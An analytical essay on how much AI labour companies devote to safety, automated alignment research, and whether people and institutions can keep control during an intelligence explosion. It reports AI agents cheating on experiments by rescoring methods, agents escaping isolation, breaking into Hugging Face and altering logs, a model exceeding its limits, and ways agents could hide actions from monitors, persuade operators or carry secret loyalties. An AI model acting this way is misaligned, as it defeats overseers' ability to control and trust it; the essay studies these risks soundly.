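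Whether the number of safety researchers matters more than their share of all researchers depends on the work they have to do. If alignment is one hard problem that only has to be solved once, 50,000 safety researchers should solve it sooner than 50 would. If every advance in capabilities creates new safety problems, their share matters more, because the company's other 950,000 researchers will also create those problems faster.

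A thousandfold larger workforce would speed up both kinds of research by less than a thousandfold, because extra researchers bring less than proportional gains. With Forethought's median p of 0.3 for AI research, progress would be 1,000^0.3, or about eight, times as fast. Nobody has measured p for safety research, so the table below uses a few possible values to show how much the outcome depends on it, with capabilities research always at eight times today's pace.

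| p for safety research | Pace of safety research, compared with today | Safety progress for each step in capabilities, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2× | a quarter |
| 0.3 | 8× | the same |
| 0.5 | 32× | four times |

A constant share would therefore leave safety better off only if extra labour helped safety research more than capabilities research. The main reason to expect this is that much safety research needs little compute, and some theoretical work needs almost none, whereas capabilities research needs a great deal. If σ for labour and compute is low, a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back the 950,000 capabilities researchers more than the 50,000 safety researchers.

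But some safety research needs a lot of compute. When Anthropic researchers looked for the concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet represents internally, they said that finding all of them would take much more compute than training the model. Anthropic has also argued that it has to build frontier models to do safety research on them. If that is right, the compute needed for safety research would grow along with the models.

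AI systems would also have to be about as good at safety research as at the rest of AI research, and someone would have to be able to tell good results from bad ones. The results would have to arrive before the company started using the systems they were meant to make safe.

### How much safety a company would need

Assigning a constant share of AI researchers to safety would be less reassuring if the required share changed. AI safety researchers use the term "safety tax" for the investment developers must make to keep the risk acceptable. More capable AI could help people do safety research and negotiate treaties, whereas progress in most technologies, such as solar panels, does little to help with either. The safety tax at one stage of AI development therefore depends partly on what AI systems learned to do at the stage before.

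The safety tax rises if AI automates capabilities research before safety research, because new systems then arrive faster than people can make them safe. It falls if safety research is automated first. Capabilities research seems likely to be automated first because its success is easier to measure. Researchers can check whether a change to a training method improves a model's test scores, but good alignment research may require judgement about questions that nobody can test yet.

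The tax might be highest when AI systems are mildly to moderately superhuman. Systems about as clever as people have limited ways to cause a catastrophe on their own, especially while their developers are watching for it. Strongly superhuman systems could cause one, but by then researchers might have a mature theory of how to align them. Systems between these two levels could be dangerous before that theory exists. Automation is also likely to be most uneven during this period, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and still behind in others.

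This account is speculative, but it shows two ways that projecting today's allocation could go wrong. A company that kept devoting 5% to safety might do more than it needed at first and far too little a year later. It might also find it easier to increase that share by then, if AI had helped rival companies or governments agree on limits.

### Six to eighteen months

Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean the period when AI has largely automated AI research but isn't yet uncontrollably powerful. She imagines the public learning that it has perhaps 6, 12 or 18 months before "radical superintelligence", and thinks society should use that time to move AI labour from capabilities research to protective work.

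The plan needs a window of at least about six months, and people have to notice it. If AI went from ordinary to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, they would probably find out too late. AI systems would also have to be good at the right things. Cotra describes an unlucky case in which they are brilliant at improving learning algorithms and bad at everything else, so the company knows that a general superintelligence is coming but its AI systems can't help it prepare. She expects a milder version of this problem for work such as negotiation and moral philosophy. But much of safety research resembles ordinary machine learning research, and Cotra's friends who do safety research already get big speed-ups from AI.

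With the figures from the 5% example and p at 0.3, a six-month window would allow about four years' worth of today's safety research, and an 18-month window about 12 years' worth. If the company raised the share of its AI researchers working on safety from 5% to 50%, safety research would go only about twice as fast, and capabilities research would slow by less than a fifth. The gain would be larger if the company also moved experiment compute to safety. Still, doubling the length of the window could help safety research as much as a tenfold increase in its share of researchers.

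Cotra also wants a longer window. If it seemed likely to last one year, she would vote to stretch it to ten or more. She would rather have AI advance slowly throughout than stop for ten years and then jump ahead. She sees moving labour to safety as a partial pause, since a company can choose how much to move.

She guesses that the plan would most likely fail because the companies wouldn't move much labour to safety, rather than because alignment turned out to be too hard. None of the three had said what fraction of its AI or human labour would go to safety at that stage, and each would be under enormous pressure from competitors. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people might put only 100 of them on safety, or 0.1%, far less than in the 5% example.

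Slow decisions could have the same result even in a company that wanted to act. Cotra says that large organisations find sudden changes difficult, and thinks they would do much better if they raised the safety share gradually as models improved. Outside funders might make up some of the shortfall by paying for AI labour, but they would have to buy it from the same few companies. During crunch time a company might keep its best models to itself, or charge a price based on what the chips would be worth to its own research. Cotra suggests that funders protect themselves by investing in chip companies, or even by buying GPUs and renting them out until needed.

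### What automated alignment researchers can do now

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI systems can do useful alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes one on supervising a model more capable than its supervisor. A weak model taught a stronger one by giving it example answers, with the weak model standing in for people and the stronger one for a future AI. A training method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

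Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their results on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour for each copy.

The improvement didn't always carry over to other problems. On new tasks, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it had released commercially, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. That was a single attempt with a simple scoring method, so it doesn't rule out better results later. It is still the most relevant of these tests, because the companies' plan is about frontier models.

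In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small, openly available model.

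Each copy read earlier research and the other copies' results, proposed a training method, and submitted its code to a separate AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the copy trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. An evaluator then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

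The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts.

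The costs support the view that some safety research is cheap. Running one agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. If each attempt took half an hour of training on one chip, 150 attempts would need only about 75 chip-hours. A company could do a huge amount of this work without taking much from its other research. But harder failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and studying them would take many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

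In an early test of the plan, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and found one, with about 2,400 examples, that brought the unfinished model to 65% on an automated behaviour test. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

That is impressive for so little data, but the test was favourable in several ways. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of behaviour test to choose its data, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks. The two models were also almost equally capable, whereas during an intelligence explosion a successor might be much more capable than its predecessor.

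### Who would check the work

Both experiments used problems with a score, and many alignment problems don't have one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research could fail even if the AI researchers weren't trying to sabotage it. Important parts of alignment depend on judgements that people find hard to check. AI researchers could make systematic mistakes in those judgements without being aware of it, and their human supervisors could miss the mistakes too. The company would then be confident that its next system was safe when it wasn't.

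More labour wouldn't necessarily help with this. If the 50 human safety researchers in the 5% example had to check the work of 50,000 AI researchers, each person would be responsible for 1,000 of them. Based on the April experiment, Anthropic similarly suggested that the main bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluating results instead of thinking of ideas.

Cheating by AI agents means their work needs more checking. In the April experiment, one agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. In August, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent rescored an unchanged method to try for a luckier result. The researchers caught and excluded these cases, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid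 detection.

These results give companies a reason to assign AI researchers to safety work, because it takes few resources and produces visible improvements. They also suggest that a manager who wanted such improvements would put AI researchers on failures that already have benchmarks. Rare or unfamiliar failures could then get very little attention, even if a large share of the AI researchers worked on safety.

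### What companies have promised since

OpenAI is one of the leading AI companies, and its behaviour since the summer of 2026 is some evidence against assuming that companies' past priorities will simply continue. On 18 August it paused some model work, while its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on, having insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that new safety requirements were slowing its releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

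OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the August changes to a visible failure, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. The post listed alignment research among the areas it was strengthening, but the 20% of extra compute that Constantin reported was for monitoring. Companies have strong reasons to pay for safety work that lets them resume training or sell a more reliable product. They have less reason to pay for research into a kind of misalignment that hasn't yet caused trouble, and the plan for aligning successors would often require such research.

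No frontier developer seems to have promised a share of its AI labour or compute for safety research since Cotra pointed out the lack of numbers. Newer commitments take other forms. In February 2026 OpenAI gave £5.6 million to a fund for outside alignment research run by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The sum is fixed, and tiny next to the roughly $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute that year.

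In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work with its internal models and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. This access might let the organisations discover that safety research was getting very little labour, but the agreement doesn't oblige OpenAI to give it more.

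It would be hard to bind companies to spend a set share of their compute on safety. Cotra thinks a contract in which rivals each promised half their compute would probably break competition law unless governments made an exception. A legal requirement would need a definition of safety research and inspectors with the technical knowledge to apply it to each team's work. She suggests that companies begin by reporting how they divide human labour, internal AI use and model training between safety and capabilities. Regular reports would show whether the safety share was rising before crunch time, while a company could still change it gradually.

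## Who could still decide: bargaining power and human oversight

Figures showing that a company was neglecting safety would matter only if someone could make it change course. Several groups can do that today because each controls something the company needs. Researchers can quit or speak out. Boards appoint chief executives, and investors provide money. Suppliers control chips and data centres, while governments control law, land and much of the electricity system. If AI systems did the research, some of these groups would lose their influence much sooner than others.

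### What each group could still withhold

Human researchers would probably lose the most bargaining power. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. The threat worked because the company could do little without them. A company with a million AI researchers could carry on without its human ones. The human researchers could still speak out, as Jan Leike did about his team's shortage of compute, but they would have less to reveal if they no longer did the research.

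Human researchers' leverage might rise before it falls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be far too high. But if AI makes each researcher several times as productive, the company loses several times as much research when one resigns, until it finds a replacement. Researchers who want a say over safety or compute therefore have a reason to bargain now, before their employer can do without them.

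A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive would remain after automation. It might grow, since the staff could no longer reverse the decision by threatening to leave. But the AI researchers would take instructions from whoever controlled the right accounts. If a dismissed chief executive kept that control, the board would need help from security staff, a cloud provider or the courts.

Investors' leverage depends on how long an intelligence explosion lasts. Anthropic's compute cost about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so a developer on that scale can't go long without customers or new funding. It might still have enough cash for a few months of rapid progress. Investors who thought a company was close to superhuman AI might also be more eager to fund it than to withhold money.

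Chip makers would have the same problem with timing. If a developer's compute would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, losing access to new chips would leave it with 26% less compute than it would have had after three months, 70% less after a year and 91% less after two. Withholding chips could therefore do little to stop a short software explosion, but it could badly hurt a developer in a longer one.

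The operator of a data centre could turn the machines off the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so other companies have this power over them. Google owns the chips that Google DeepMind uses, so no outside supplier could turn them off. An operator would have to be willing to lose the customer. SpaceX, for example, would give up $1.25 billion a month if it withdrew from its contract with Anthropic.

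Governments could order an operator to shut down, or block access to particular models, as the United States did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These powers don't depend on whether people or AI systems do the research. But officials would have to know what was happening and want to intervene. In 2026 the Trump administration encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

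### If one actor could out-think the rest

All these groups need to recognise when to use their leverage. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power, whether between states, between branches of government or inside companies, "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first. Someone with secret access to a superhuman system could use it to persuade key decision-makers.

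The strength of this argument depends on how a check works. A cleverer argument can fool a regulator who has to judge a company's safety case, but an electricity company can cut the power without understanding the safety case. Superhuman intelligence would therefore first undermine checks that rely on judgement. It could still weaken physical checks indirectly, for example by hiding the reason to use them or by persuading the people in charge to wait.

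Leaders have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out an order, and employees can warn the public. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that if AI systems did these jobs, a small group could seize power without having to win over or fool those people.

They describe three ways this might happen. The head of an institution could make its AI workforce personally loyal to him or her. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that testers fail to detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. In each case, the AI would only have to replace the people whose refusal to cooperate would have mattered.

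The same argument applies to an ordinary compute budget. Several people at OpenAI knew that managers had turned down the Superalignment team's requests, and some of them told a journalist. If a chief executive could tell an AI system how to divide the compute, the decision would not need any manager's agreement, and perhaps nobody else would know enough to complain.

A leader who relied on AI this way would also take a risk. One commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because that person would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. This risk gives a cautious leader a reason to keep people in sensitive jobs, but a leader who trusted the AI more than the staff would ignore it.

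#### Whether anything would hold such an actor back

AI researchers run on chips in large data centres that need constant power, and however clever they are, they stop when the operator turns the machines off. Shutting down a data centre would not be enough if copies were already running elsewhere. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems could form networks outside their operators' infrastructure that would be hard to contain. But a frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so escaped copies would probably struggle to match the original workforce.

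Rivals a few months behind might also limit what a leading company could do. Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and they cite an estimate that openly available models lag the best closed ones by four months. But a four-month lag would matter much more as progress sped up.

In their scenario where progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months, a rival might follow the same path four months behind the leader. The leader's software would start out a little less than twice as efficient as the rival's, and would be more than 20 times as efficient by the time the leader reached ten times today's pace. The rival could catch up somewhat by copying methods or hiring people who know them. It couldn't make up the difference with chips, because no developer has anything like 20 times as many as its closest competitors.

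A government could step in before the gap became that large, but this would create a different danger. Chan and colleagues note that if a state automated its key functions, it would need support from fewer people to seize or keep power. As safeguards, they suggest requiring government AI systems to obey the law and publishing key information about how those systems should behave. They also want citizens to have timely access to AI that could help them detect and challenge abuses. Someone would still have to enforce these rules if the government wanted to break them.

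Bargaining seems likely to continue after research is automated, but with fewer participants, because most employees would lose their leverage while data-centre owners and governments kept theirs. The persistence view is therefore more convincing about arguments between large organisations than about arguments inside them.

### Control by limiting what AI can do

People might keep control of AI without being able to out-think it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the important question is how much power an AI system has, meaning its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely but deny that capable systems must become powerful. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence expect very capable systems to gain power, so they focus on giving those systems the right goals, whereas Narayanan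 and Kapoor would focus on limiting the systems' power.

They don't want a person to approve every action. That person would either end up approving everything without checking, or lose business to a competitor who skipped the step. Their alternatives mostly come from older fields such as cyber security and accident prevention:

- Audits assess a system before use and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring alerts people when the system departs from its expected behaviour.
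- Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires.
- Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- Reversible actions let people undo mistakes.

To control compute, a company could, for example, let AI researchers launch any experiment below a certain number of GPU-hours but require a manager's approval for larger ones. The AI researchers would not have permission to raise the limit. Managers would then make a few large decisions a week instead of thousands of small ones, and they might still be able to keep up if research ran ten times faster.

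Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying its tasks, mainly because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. Part of their evidence is that Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, leads the market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had weaker safety records and failed.

But customers and regulators can see car crashes. If an AI researcher quietly did bad safety work inside a company, the company might lose no customers for months. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves leave military AI out of their analysis, and they accept that a very large company could cause a catastrophe before the market punished it for being careless.

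Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more deeply with Chan and colleagues about whether people who use AI tools can keep up with AI working alone. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

The persuasion part of that prediction already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that people often give to charity willingly. But the finding makes it riskier to assume that AI couldn't talk the people who operate the controls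 out of using them.

People could also give up control voluntarily. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, discusses an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could defer to AI on most or all of a company's big decisions. A chief executive could still overrule the AI, but might have no independent way to tell when to do so. Least privilege would limit what the AI could do directly, but wouldn't stop it from persuading the chief executive to approve other actions.

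### AI systems that check each other

If people couldn't check AI systems on their own, they could use other AI systems to help. In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect an intelligence explosion to come from billions of people interacting with an even larger number of AI agents. They think the usual picture of a single superhuman mind is almost certainly wrong. All three belong to a research team at Google.

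Part of their evidence comes from their earlier study of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced something like a debate, in which different voices questioned and corrected each other, although nobody had trained the models to do this. When the researchers amplified the debate, the models did better on hard problems.

Evans and colleagues conclude that developers should put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. Developers now commonly train a model by having people rate its answers, which the essay compares to a parent correcting a child, but that method would not scale to billions of agents. Courts manage large numbers of people through defined roles, such as judge and lawyer, that work regardless of who fills them, and agents could have similar roles.

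Governments would then have AI systems to check the systems used by companies and other branches of government. A labour department's system could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's could assess whether the executive's AI met constitutional standards. People would remain part of these institutions alongside the agents. Chan and colleagues also want governments to buy AI tools that strengthen checks between branches, so the idea appeals to people with very different expectations about an intelligence explosion.

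This could preserve checks on power if the AI systems doing the checking were about as capable as those they checked. A regulator would need access to frontier models and enough chips to run them, at a time when developers might be keeping both for their own research. Government oversight would then have to compete for scarce compute, and a regulator that didn't get enough would be much less able to regulate.

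The systems would also have to be independent, because an auditor and an audited company that used the same model could share the same mistakes or the same secret loyalty. Evans and colleagues support their proposal with analogies to human institutions and report no tests of AI auditors. A debate inside one model is also weak evidence of whether separate AI systems would expose each other's misconduct.

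In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Agüera y Arcas says that today's democracies, economies and legal systems were not designed for AI that advances this fast. His view doesn't fully fit either side. In line with the persistence view, he and his co-authors expect institutions and human involvement to continue, but they think people will have to build many of those institutions from scratch.

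### The training pauses of 2026

An incident in July 2026 tested some of these ideas. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from each other. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions.

Isolating agents and restricting their access, the kinds of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, both failed. The incident is also awkward for Evans and colleagues, because the many agents cooperated in misconduct instead of checking it. But OpenAI had not assigned any of those agents to police the others, so the incident did not test the institutions that the essay proposes.

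People were also slow to find out. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If AI research moved ten times faster, the nine days from the start of the attack to that conclusion would cover three months of research at today's pace. Better monitoring could shorten the delay, but it would have to improve about as fast as the research sped up.

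Once the companies knew, they were able to stop work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. The pause included two weeks without reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

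OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI tightened security and blocked internet access. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

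OpenAI also shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The decision delayed income from a finished product, so it is better evidence of restraint than a promise about future models.

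These decisions show that in 2026 people could still stop frontier training and hold back a model, even when a rival might benefit. They could do this even with imperfect controls. OpenAI's agents got past several safeguards but did not prevent anyone from ending the runs.

In each case, though, the company decided to stop. Public embarrassment and legal risk may well have influenced OpenAI, but no regulator, supplier or investor is known to have ordered it to pause. The events are therefore much better evidence that managers could control their own systems than that anyone outside the company could make them stop.

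#### Stopping a run and slowing a company

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on AI developers to slow down. He proposed that companies embed outside evaluators and coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators whether or not other companies did. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. Trump and Huang lead the government and the main chip supplier, each of which could have put real pressure on the developers.

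METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an 11-week review of the company's internal data, which covered the weeks before and after the essay. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's own models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

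Human researchers remained in control of the work, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But controlling individual projects did not lead the researchers to slow the research overall. Anthropic could have assigned less compute to research at any time, but it would have put only itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carried on. Amodei's proposal for coordination was meant to solve that problem, which a promise to embed evaluators does not solve.

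Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord could make companies more open about what they are doing, but it doesn't let the government or a rival stop a company that breaks its word.

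Amodei has since called for legislation and set out principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents his five central elements as a minimum and opposes letting federal law broadly override state laws. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, even if it sets a good example on safety. A law that applied to every developer would reduce the pressure to race, at least within one country.

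### What outside evaluators could see

Evaluators inside the companies might give governments and the public enough information to use their leverage. In October Anthropic began giving six METR researchers roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic compared this to stationing permanent inspectors in large banks. Bank inspectors, however, work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank.

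OpenAI's November agreements with four outside organisations include one with Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. Its terms differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, data, monitoring systems and staff |
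| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |
| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the access may improve.

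METR could publish the main conclusions of its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This assessment was separate from the new embedded arrangement, whose terms allow fewer redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

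That concern is reasonable, and would become more serious during an intelligence explosion, when a single research method could be worth months of progress. It also means outsiders would have to trust the evaluators most when the stakes were highest. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models. The arrangement is voluntary, so a company that disliked METR's findings could end it.

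Evaluators with full access would still have to interpret what they saw. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November review of public models, warns that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

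Companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed their own safety thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, and it was prudent of Anthropic not to wait for proof. But it could also have considered only the released model and not declared the threshold met.

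### When AI leads most of the research

All of this happened while people still directed most AI research. By Anthropic's count, Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research work in August. Managers who paused a training run could ask the people who had designed it what had gone wrong, and those people could work on something else during the pause.

If AI led most of the research, managers could still turn off the chips, but they would find it harder to know when to turn them off and when to restart them. Chan and colleagues expect that as people become less involved, they will lose both the opportunities and the expertise to notice problems. They add that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably for oversight, and that misaligned systems could sabotage the development of their successors. OpenAI has already begun to depend on AI for this kind of decision. Before it restarted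 training in October, it used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which is a good reason to use them, but a misaligned agent could have hidden some of the flaws it found.

Pausing would also set a company back further. With AI leading most projects, suspending the agents would stop nearly all of the company's research, rather than part of it. At ten times today's pace, an 11-day pause would give up almost four months of progress at the current rate, and a rival that kept going could use that time to take the lead. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of whether managers would accept that loss, or whether anyone else could force them to.

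## Whether institutions can be predicted past such a change

Almost everything we know about how companies and governments divide compute comes from a period when people made the important decisions. Social scientists always face a version of this problem because, as the political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016) notes in a book review, all their evidence about how societies behave comes from the past. That evidence is usually still useful, because next year's institutions resemble this year's. The original discontinuity view was that superhuman intelligence would end this resemblance altogether, making forecasts beyond that point worthless.

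### The opaque wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would be able to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity", a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

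Vinge reasoned that animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures, while people can test ideas in their heads, often thousands of times faster. He argued that machines able to do this far faster than people would make the future as different from human history as people are from other animals. He added that science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

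Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind like a person's that runs much faster, from "strong" superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a dog would add up to any human insight. He expected most of the strangeness to come from strong superhumanity. A million AI systems that matched human experts and thought 30 times as fast would be closer to the weak kind, so Vinge's essay gives little reason to discard every existing model of institutions as soon as a company has such systems.

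Vinge himself predicted that laws against building superhuman machines would fail, because the economic and military advantages were so large that somebody else would build them first. This is an ordinary argument about incentives, and he trusted it up to the point past which he thought the future could not be predicted.

### An explosion without a wall

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, complained that people were mixing up three separate ideas about the Singularity. He gave each a core claim and a strong claim:

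| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology helps to create more technology, so the recent past understates future change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon | Minds cleverer than people would create a future different in kind from the past | People can predict nothing about that future |
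| Intelligence explosion | Cleverer minds can design minds cleverer still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, up to superintelligence |

Although the core claims support each other, the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will neither speed up progress nor make it unpredictable.

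An intelligence explosion doesn't imply an event horizon, because the first is about how fast AI improves and the second is about what people can know. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong event-horizon claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally good player could predict. But a weak player could predict that Deep Blue would win and obey the rules. Similarly, a forecaster could expect AI researchers to use all the compute they were given without knowing which experiments they would run.

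To conclude that institutions can't be predicted past an intelligence explosion, one must also assume that minds people can't predict would take over the decisions institutions now make. That may well happen eventually, but an explosion could begin with the same executives and officials in charge, because a superhuman AI researcher need not be better than people at anything except AI research. Those executives and officials would be about as predictable as before, though they would have much less time to decide.

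Vinge softened his claim in 1998, after the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on the essay. Vinge still leaned towards the strong version but was more confident of a mild one, in which progress by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He also found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

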